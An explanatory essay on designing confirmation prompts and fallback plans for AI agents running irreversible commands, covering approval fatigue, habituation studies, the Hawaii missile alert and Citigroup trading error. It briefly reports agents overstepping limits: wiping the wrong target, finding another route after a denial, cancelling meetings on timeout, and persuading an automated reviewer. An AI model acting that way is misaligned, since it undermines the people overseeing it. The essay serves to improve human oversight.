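A person can answer a confirmation in time and still approve a command they should have refused. Every such approval lowers r, the chance that a confirmation catches an error. Air traffic controllers missed over a third of readback errors even though listening for them was part of the job. People who answer software prompts may have stopped reading them, may see what they expect to see, or may read carefully but lack the one fact they need.

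### What a 93% approval rate shows

In its post on how it built auto mode, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which it links to approval fatigue. Its August 2026 announcement gives a newer figure of 97%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve carelessly, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that deserve approval. Suppose an agent asks for permission to run 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the user approves 930. The user may have refused all ten dangerous commands along with 60 harmless ones, or may have approved all ten. A high rate does show that most prompts interrupt the user without changing what the agent does.

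According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Finding out whether reviewers are really checking requires planting errors and counting how many they catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

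The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own data at risk, so engineers responsible for a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. Still, 13.6% is close to the 10% assumed earlier for a badly distracted engineer. With r that low, the break-even probability of error for a two-minute reply is about 15%.

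### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that visual processing fell sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance et al. (2018) had 102 students download and rank phone apps outside the laboratory every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as permission to delete their photos, and had been told they could lose course credit if they ignored this too often. At the start they refused 87% of the apps that requested a forbidden permission. By the end, students who always saw the same layout refused 55%, while those whose warnings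 kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

These students knew the rule and saw fewer than five warnings a day, so habituation doesn't require hundreds of prompts. Changing the layout slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

Making people use the information seems to work better than making it more noticeable. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeatedly showed participants the same dialog box, then changed the text in one field. With an ordinary dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by about two-thirds. Repetition caused no such drop in the two designs that forced people to interact with the field.

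Longer reviews show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. Part of the rise may reflect deserved trust, since the approval rate doesn't measure how much of the code was bad.

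Asking for approval less often may help, but it may not be enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can make an agent less safe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked about every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", which cut the prompts from 18 to about 11.

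The group with fewer prompts blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of what the agent asked about. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The two designs differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of prompts. Anthropic's testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, so fatigue within a session can't explain most of their mistakes.

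### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the early findings of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

A supervisor started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by phoning the incoming officers and playing a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but included the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". Two minutes after the call, the officer chose the live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes".

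The prompt used the same words for a test and a live alert, so it didn't show which one the officer had selected. It also gave the officer no further chance to read the text. It asked how sure the officer was, which is a poor question for someone who is confident but wrong.

A better prompt, such as "Send a LIVE missile alert to the whole state?", would probably have stopped an officer who meant to send a test but picked the wrong line of the menu, but one who thought a missile was coming would have clicked "yes" even faster. Wiley could not say which had happened because the officer refused to speak to investigators. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, concluded that the officer believed the threat was real.

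Other officers in the room had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. Asking one of them would have taken a few seconds, but no agency rule required it. Afterwards, the agency required two officers to validate every alert and test.

The agency could stop further transmission but could not recall messages that phones had already displayed. It had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one through the same channels.

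### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The software could not get the index price that morning, so it used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was looking for 58 million, saw it, and continued. The number was just the mistaken input with a minus sign, although other fields on the same screen showed the basket's correct value.

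A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Its buttons were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The warning that should have shown the basket's total value showed instead that the figure could not be found because market data was lacking. The trader overrode the warnings without scrolling through them. Separate limits that no trader could override stopped $248 billion of the orders.

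The last box displayed the total for the rest, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell. The trader clicked "OK". Missing information can't explain this approval, because the correct total was on the screen. The trader had just seen the expected figure and dismissed hundreds of warnings, and may have treated the last box as a formality.

Citigroup's systems sold $1.4 billion of shares over the next 14 minutes, before the trader noticed a strange position in another program and cancelled the rest. The firm lost $48 million on the trade, and two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), traders could easily click through the pop-ups, and the firm's New York desk already had a limit on a basket's total value that traders could not override. After the incident, Citigroup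 set the same kind of limit in London, at $4 billion. This would have stopped the whole basket, but stopping a mistaken $3 billion order would still depend on somebody reading the prompt.

### Facts the prompt leaves out

Someone may read every word of a confirmation prompt and still not know the fact that makes the action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a file called report.csv to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the user had said to send only summary totals, and several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file.

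They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
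| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the fullest, best-arranged prompt, people took 17 seconds longer than with the short description and caught 31 more of every hundred harmful requests. At the stuck-node prices, those seconds cost about $1,400, so the longer prompt is worth using when the chance of a wrong target is above about 0.9%. Arranging the facts seemed to help beyond adding them, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the difference between the last two prompts could be anything from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Each of these prompts failed in 7 of 30 cases where the harm depended on a chain of several steps.

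Even with the simplest prompt, these volunteers caught 45% of the harmful requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half of the requests were harmful, which gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious. An on-call engineer who has approved fifty correct commands in a row has much less reason to suspect the next one.

Approval prompts in real agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. One such prompt was for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script.

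Agents that review actions need the facts in front of them too. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens, on tasks such as confirming a scan that would endanger a patient with a pacemaker. When asked whether to go ahead, the agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the decisive fact was in the record on screen, but in only 2–14% if they had read it several screens earlier. A second agent asked the stuck-node question would therefore still need a complete message.

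A prompt can also hide an error by repeating the agent's own label for the target. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The user would have truthfully answered yes to "Cancel your job?", because that wording doesn't show which job the agent had wrongly decided was the user's. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose from its automatic reviewer for a related reason: the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision with a persuasive explanation.

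### What the message should contain

These failures suggest six things to include in a confirmation of an irreversible command:

- The exact name of the object, taken from the system. "Your job" and "the stuck node" are interpretations.
- The environment. Hawaii's software used the same words for test and live alerts.
- The number of objects and their size, with the total first. Citigroup's trader needed one number and got 711 lines.
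- What nobody will be able to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making this visible in permission prompts. Its participants admitted to sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so it belongs near the top.
- The nearest other reading of the instruction. The engineer may not know that a second node fits the description.
- What the agent will do if nobody answers. Otherwise an engineer might assume that silence stops the command, or that it permits it.

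In the running example, suppose the agent leans towards the node that never finishes a query, while the engineer means the one that stopped copying changes. A poor message would be:

> The stuck database node is blocking recovery. I'm going to wipe it and rebuild the cluster. OK?

The engineer agrees, thinking of the other node, and the agent destroys the customer records. A good message, with invented names and sizes, would be:

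> Which node should I wipe, **prod-db-4** or **prod-db-7**? Both are in production and look stuck, and I found no backup of either, so a wipe is permanent. **prod-db-4** holds 610 GB of customer accounts. It accepts connections but never finishes a query. **prod-db-7** holds 340 GB of order history. It stopped copying changes at 01:52. I will wipe only the node whose full name you send, and neither if you don't reply.

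The opening question shows the engineer that there are two candidates, which the poor message leaves out. "OK" doesn't answer it, so an engineer replying by reflex has to stop and choose. An engineer who has confused the two names can still notice the mistake from the symptom or the contents. Someone who believes a backup exists will also learn that the agent couldn't find one.

The good message takes perhaps 20 seconds to read, about 15 seconds longer than the poor one, and the extra time adds $1,250 to the cost of the outage. If the two nodes are equally likely, the message recovers that cost if it raises r by half a percentage point. An agent with only one plausible candidate can put the same facts into a readback that starts with "Wipe prod-db-4?" and leave out the alternative.

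The names, sizes and environment should come from a fresh lookup, and the harness can insert them into the message. If a lookup fails, the harness should show that beside the question. Citigroup's software did report that it couldn't find the total, but in a list that the trader never read.

### Typing a name, listing the effects, asking a second person

Some software makes people type an object's name before deleting it. This forces them to use the information, as in the designs that resisted habituation in the dialog experiments. But the software should make people supply the name from their own knowledge, then compare it with the command. If GitLab's engineer had been told to "type db1 to continue", they might have copied the name without thinking. If asked which server they meant to wipe, they would have typed "db2", and the software could have refused because the session was on db1.

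A dry run lists what a command would affect without carrying it out. It catches errors hidden by a harmless description, as in the cases of the linked folders and the DataTalks.Club database. People may dismiss a long list, as they did Citigroup's warnings, so it should start with the total and anything outside the expected place. The real command should then act on the saved list, because a new search might return different objects. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend checking again if an action's details change after a person has reviewed it.

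A second person can catch a false belief that would lead the first person to confirm the command whatever the screen showed, as the other officers in Hawaii could have done. This works only if the second person has separate evidence, unlike the pilots at Kegworth, who shared the same wrong belief. A colleague who reads only the agent's message is in much the same position as those pilots, and should also check the node or the earlier conversation about it.

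The times below are rough estimates, priced at $5,000 a minute.

| Form | Added time | Outage cost | Best at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the name from knowledge | 5 s | $417 | Reflexive approval, wrong session | A wrong decision about which object to delete |
| Dry run with a short list | 15 s | $1,250 | Too many objects, a command that doesn't match its description | A wrong object that looks plausible |
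| Second person in the room | 15 s | $1,250 | A false belief held by one person | A belief that both share |
| Second person on call | 5 min | $25,000 | The same | The same |

Typing a name is quick enough to require for almost any irreversible command, and so is a dry run when the tool supports one. A second person's check is harder to justify during an outage. Suppose the engineer's answer leaves a 1% chance of a wrong target, and a colleague would catch half of the remaining errors. The colleague's check then saves $2,500 on average. That justifies a 15-second check by someone already in the room, but not a five-minute wait to wake someone up. If a holding action had cut the cost of the outage to $500 a minute, the five-minute wait would cost $2,500, about as much as the check saves.

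## When to ask, and what to do until the answer comes

Waiting for confirmation delays an action only while the agent has nothing else useful to do, so d in the decision rule counts only the agent's idle minutes. Suppose the engineer takes 12 minutes to reply, and the agent needs 8 minutes to bring up a replacement node before wiping anything. Asking after that work is done adds 12 minutes to the outage, and the break-even probability of error is about 13%. Asking first and working during the wait adds 4 minutes, and the break-even probability is about 4.5%.

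### Questions to ask before an outage

An agent can ask an engineer some questions days before anything breaks, when a slow reply does no harm. It can ask which nodes hold the only copy of their data, whom to call if the engineer doesn't reply, and which holding actions it may take by itself. The agent can't use these answers to determine which node the engineer means during an outage, but it will have less to ask then.

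Agents rarely think of such questions. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as personal assistants to simulated users with preferences they did not volunteer, such as avoiding crowded events. The agent could ask about preferences during everyday tasks. Later the user went offline, and the agent faced tasks where the right choice depended on one of those preferences. Agents given the relevant preference scored 62 to 77 percentage points higher than agents left to ask for themselves. Prompts that encouraged asking closed at most 15.5% of the gap.

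The gap would be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent without the preference usually failed. Still, a company should write its own list of questions and have the engineer answer them at the start of each shift.

### How long an answer stays useful

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They took 84 tasks with a missing piece of information and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent normally needs. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions from the start, and separately without ever supplying the information. The experiment had more than 6,000 runs in all. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas (short jobs with software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair).

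The table gives pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. A goal is what the user wants produced, an input is where the data is, and a constraint is a rule the result must satisfy.

| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
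| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but the gain was gone by 70% of the way through the task. Learning missing inputs helped until about halfway, although by then the advantage was only three percentage points, or roughly one case in 28.

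The detailed results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all beat no answer, even at 90%. The clearest support for the claim is the MCP-Atlas result for inputs at 90%, a difference of about two cases. On TheAgentCompany, answers about goals did no better than no answer even at 10%, so lateness can't explain that result.

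Gulati and colleagues explain the decline in an answer's value by commitment, the share of an agent's steps so far that depended on the missing information. If C is that share, an answer keeps at most 1 − C of its original value. An agent that assumes the wrong file format at the start builds all its later work on that assumption. For the stuck node, C stays near zero while the agent collects logs and brings up a replacement, then jumps to 1 when it wipes a node. An answer that arrives just before the wipe is as useful as an early one, except that the outage lasts longer, but after the wipe an answer is worthless.

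The study also let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, although the prompt warned that critical information might be missing. On average, GPT-5.2's questions came 43% of the way through a session and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. The paper calls this too late to ask about goals, but on these tasks the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. All three models are now old, but asking midway would still lose time in an outage, because the engineer can't start replying until the question arrives.

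An agent that works while it waits must also notice when the answer arrives. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) gave models corrections while they were reasoning about a mathematics or image problem. The models could use the corrections, but accuracy fell when they came later, in some cases because the model had already answered. A harness should therefore check for new messages immediately before it runs an irreversible command.

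### Searching, working or asking

While it waits, an agent can also look for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also send a question to a person who is only sometimes available, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds first.

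Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. Let s be the initial probability that they do, and f the probability that one search finds the answer if it is there. After n failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(n) = s·f·(1 − f)ⁿ / (1 − s + s·(1 − f)ⁿ)

If s is 60% and f is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 8% after three, and 2% after five.

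In the paper's example with these values, the person is available in half of the periods. Each period of delay costs 1 unit, each search 0.1 and each answer 1. The best moment to ask then depends on the fee for sending a question, which represents the interruption:

| Fee for sending a question | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
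| 60 | After six failed searches |

After asking, the agent should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, until five searches have failed. With the stuck-node values and one-minute periods, the fee is only 0.01 units, so the agent should ask at once and search the incident channel while it waits. Reading the alert for five seconds first is still sensible, because five seconds is much shorter than a period.

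An agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do. In another example, there is an even chance that the records hold the answer, and a single search would show whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but an agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately because the person can answer while it works. The chance that the person has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%. Letting the agent withdraw questions has the same effect on the person's workload in that example, but lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. In both cases, a company that judges its agents by how rarely they interrupt people would penalise the better policy.

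### Several agents and one engineer

When several agents are waiting for the same person, ranking their questions by urgency may not be the best way to limit the delay. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task alone is always best, and give this example.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
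| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total loss of 6.10 rather than 6.14. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, which gives 7.36 rather than 7.65. Agent A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C. The agents therefore need a shared queue that takes account of all the open questions.

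In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It beat a policy that ignores the competition for attention by about 2% with four tasks and 12% with 48. In a trial with real language-model agents making purchasing decisions, when searches were expensive, it saved 11% if the person was rarely available and nothing if the person was always available.

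In this model, every answer is correct and no agent ever acts on a guess. An on-call agent therefore can't use the model to decide when to stop waiting, and the model gives no reason to abandon the simple default of putting questions about irreversible commands first.

### Handing over a decision and taking it back

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studies plans in which an agent gives a decision to a person but may later take it back. Each plan is written as a string of letters. H gives the decision to a person, A lets the agent decide, and D gains time by changing what other people expect. H(5)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone", and HDA adds a step to gain time before the agent decides.

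For a plan that takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is

Σ P(t)·[Q_H − W(t)] + P(no reply by T)·[Q_A − W(T)]

where the sum runs over the moments before T. P(t) is the probability that the reply comes at time t, W(t) is the loss from waiting until then, and Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions.

The team learned the need for such plans from its own software. In 2000, about ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used agents called Fridays to manage their meetings. The first version learned from examples when to ask its user, and then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided alone. Four failures followed:

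- One agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after the time limit.

A time limit does not improve the agent's judgement. Under the strategy H(5)A, the agent asks a person and makes the decision itself if no answer has come by time 5. According to Scerri and colleagues, this works well when the agent decides about as well as the person, and very badly when the person's decision is worth ten times as much as the agent's.

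The replacement planned several steps ahead and weighed the harm from a wrong decision against the harm from delay. It assigned a large loss to a mistaken cancellation, so it asked first or postponed the meeting to give the user more time. It preferred one long postponement to many short ones and could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The agents did not repeat the four failures during months of use, but the users were the group that built them, and there was no comparison group.

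The theory also shows when a time limit makes sense. An agent should stop waiting and decide for itself once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. If the loss per minute and the chance of a reply in the next minute stay constant, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because it faces the same choice every minute.

When two nodes are equally likely to be the target, the engineer's answer is worth waiting up to about 45 minutes for. If replies took ten minutes on average and silence revealed nothing about the engineer, a five-minute limit would be a mistake, but silence usually does reveal something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the engineer is at the keyboard and replies in 2 minutes on average, and a 20% chance that the engineer is asleep and takes an hour on average. At first, the expected wait is about 14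 minutes. After five minutes of silence, the engineer is probably asleep, and the expected further wait is about 45 minutes. From then on, just waiting does more harm than good, and the agent needs a different plan.

### When nobody answers

The agent can act on its best reading of the command, do nothing, or take a holding action. The table compares these choices when two nodes are equally likely to be the target and the engineer replies after 30 minutes. In this scenario, cutting both nodes off from traffic takes one minute and reduces the outage's cost to $500 a minute. A snapshot (a copy of a node's data at one moment) takes ten minutes to make and 20 to restore from.

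| What the agent does | Delay and interruption | Expected loss from a wrong wipe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes its best guess at once | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Does nothing until the engineer replies | $150,050 | $25,000 | $175,050 |
| Takes a snapshot, wipes its guess, restores if wrong | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Cuts off both nodes, then waits | $19,550 | $25,000 | $44,550 |

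Cutting off the nodes also raises the longest wait worth accepting from 45 minutes to more than seven hours, long enough for the engineer to wake up. An agent should therefore look for a holding action before it considers guessing. If there is none, it should ask someone else. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating many agents, never treats a missing answer as acceptance. An expired question stays open and goes to the waiting agent's superior, along with the original request and the evidence so far.

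*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) compares three ways to handle an unanswered approval request: refuse the action after a time limit, wait forever, or wait forever and send one reminder. Four of the five harnesses for which Joshi recorded this choice wait without limit, according to notes from informal testing. For a scheduled job that nobody is watching, Joshi recommends immediately refusing any action that would need approval. That is sound for a cleanup task, which can run again tomorrow, but in an outage the refusal should also trigger a call to a person.

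The agent can keep working while it waits. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a request for approval returns a reference number, and the agent continues with other tasks until the decision arrives. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a new flight booking overnight and buys the ticket only after getting approval in the morning.

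### Choosing a holding action

Cutting a node off from traffic is quick and leaves its data in place, but it can worsen the outage if the remaining nodes can't carry the load. The agent should check their capacity first and reconnect the node if errors increase.

A complete snapshot protects the data even if the agent later wipes the wrong node, provided someone has tested restoring from one. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran controlled experiments with files, code repositories and databases, and found that recovery depended on what the system had saved, what had changed since and which recovery route people used. A snapshot from 02:00 won't contain an order a customer placed at 02:05, so the agent should cut the node off before copying it.

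With soft deletion, the system hides an object but keeps its data for a set period. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way. Soft deletion is the best default for deletions in general, because the user can discover a mistake afterwards in time to restore the data. It doesn't help when the deletion is meant to free space on a full disk, because the data stays there.

When a command covers many objects, an agent can limit the damage from a mistake by acting on one object first. An agent told to restart 100 servers can restart one, check that customers are unaffected, and then continue in larger batches. This works only if the mistake shows up before the next batch, and a wrongly deleted archive may go unnoticed for months. It also doesn't help with the stuck node, where the first object may hold all the records that matter.

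Larger repairs can combine these methods. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS that carries out repairs in limited steps, saves the state before each one, and reverses a step if a measure of the problem's severity gets worse. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps in advance, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. However, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works, and effects outside the agent's own system, such as payments and deletions, were the least well covered.

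Even a good holding action becomes harmful if the agent keeps extending it. In the case of the meeting that was moved almost 50 times, each five-minute delay seemed minor, and the agent ignored their total. An on-call agent should set an end time for a hold, record the accumulated harm, and call someone else when the time runs out.

### When silence counts as consent

An agent could write, "I will wipe prod-db-7 in two minutes unless you object." Suppose the two nodes are equally likely to be the right target, the engineer has a 40% chance of seeing the message in time, and an engineer who sees it objects to a wrong target 90% of the time. Only 36% of wrong targets would draw an objection. After two minutes of silence, the chance of a wrong target would fall from 50% to 39%, which is still far too high for a wipe.

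The same notice is reasonable for cutting the node off from traffic, because the engineer can still object and reverse it an hour later. This follows the principle in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that telling the user is enough only while the action can still be undone. The user should have enough time to see the notice and object, and the system must keep the action reversible throughout that time.

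People can also agree in advance to what the agent will do if they don't reply, as in "If I haven't answered in ten minutes, switch to the standby copy." The permission then comes from that instruction, and the silence only triggers it. The instruction has to name the action and its target. "Use your judgement if I'm away" authorises the agent to decide, but doesn't identify the node the engineer meant.

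Without such an instruction, an agent should hold an irreversible command until someone answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the user that the agent will pause if they don't respond. *Right to History* (2026) treats an expired request as a rejection, which is equally safe for the data but can mislead the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after someone denies a request. Joshi recommends that a refusal state its source and say that the action did not happen. A message such as "nobody has answered, and nothing has been wiped" gives the agent a reason to call another engineer instead of trying a different command, as it might if it read only "denied".

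The answer may also arrive after the situation has changed. If the engineer wakes at 03:40 and replies "prod-db-7" to a question from 02:00, that node may have recovered and be serving customers again. *Right to History* checks an approved action's permissions again before running it. An agent should also check the node's state, and ask again if its original message is no longer accurate.

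## Training agents to ask and building the check into their tools

Only its training or its harness will make an agent ask early, hold a command until it gets an answer, and recheck an answer that comes late, though ordinary training can teach it to do the opposite.

### Why training for completion teaches guessing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sensibly requires agents that can change things to train only in a sandbox, a simulated copy where a mistake does no real harm. It adds human confirmation only in production, after training. But if nobody in the sandbox can answer, an agent that stops to ask which of two equally likely nodes to wipe scores 0, while one that guesses scores 0.5 on average.

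The scoring program may also miss the damage. *Learning What to Change* (2026) tested an agent that keeps students' records. Its written output passed in 169 of 180 runs (93.9%), but it left the records in the correct state in only 92 (51.1%). Training that scored only the output would have rewarded many wrong changes.

Penalising every question creates the opposite problem. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained models to work out which item in a shop a customer meant. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and each question lost 0.1. If one question is enough to identify the item, asking scores better on average when the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. With two equally likely items, guessing earns 0 on average and asking earns 0.9. If each question lost more than 1 point, the model would score best by never asking, even with two equally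 likely items.

### A reward with separate weights

A developer could give an agent 10 points for acting on the right target and subtract W points for acting on the wrong one, Q for a needless question and D for each minute of waiting. A question is needless if the agent would have picked the right target anyway. The developer can check this in a simulator by running a copy of the agent from the same point without letting it ask.

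Assume that the answer is always right and arrives after d minutes. If the agent's chance of a wrong target is p, acting at once earns 10(1 − p) − Wp on average, and asking earns 10 − Q(1 − p) − Dd. Asking is better when p is above

p* = (Q + Dd) / (10 + W + Q)

| Wrong target (W) | Needless question (Q) | Minute of waiting (D) | Reply time | Ask when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Any | 9.1% |
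| 0 | 10 | 0 | Any | 50% |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | Any | 1.0% |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 2 minutes | 3.0% |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 30 minutes | 31% |
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 2 minutes | 11% |

If a wrong target loses no points and a needless question loses 10, an agent facing two equally likely nodes gains nothing by asking. If waiting loses no points, the agent will ask as readily when the answer takes half an hour as when it takes two minutes. Deducting 1 point per minute of waiting raises the threshold for asking from 3% for a two-minute reply to 31% for a half-hour reply. Those figures are close to the stuck-node thresholds of 2.2% and 33%, because one point here is worth about $5,000.

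W should also vary between tasks, so that an agent loses far more points for a mistake on a production database than for one on a temporary file. An agent trained with one fixed W has no reason to be more careful with the database, and the agents in UnderSpecBench already ignored this difference in stakes.

A developer who trains by imitation has no such weights to set. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that a model trained to copy an ideal questioner is penalised equally for an unneeded question and a wrong answer, so it behaves the same however burdensome asking is. Their method keeps the language model fixed and has it write one possible question and one possible answer. A small trained component then picks between the two, using the rewards above. This method asked the right number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement-learning methods. In the tests, questions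 carried a fixed penalty and nobody had to wait for a reply.

### What training has achieved

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest evidence that training can improve an agent's judgement about asking. The benchmark has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. Most gaps become visible only once the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, and on 39.3% when it had to ask for it. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

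The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. Each useful question earned 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, and a final reward depended on the share of gaps the model had uncovered. The model found more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

With an average of 3.8 gaps per task, this reward makes a question worthwhile if it has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a new gap. This threshold is the same whether the gap is trivial or could destroy data, and the simulated person always answers immediately. The training therefore taught the model to notice missing information, which is only part of what an on-call agent needs.

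*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty for each harmful command to a common training method, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and each is scored against the group's average. Without the penalty, if all the attempts succeed, they get the same score and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt checked its target and another guessed. Software can detect a harmful command from the command itself and the state of the system.

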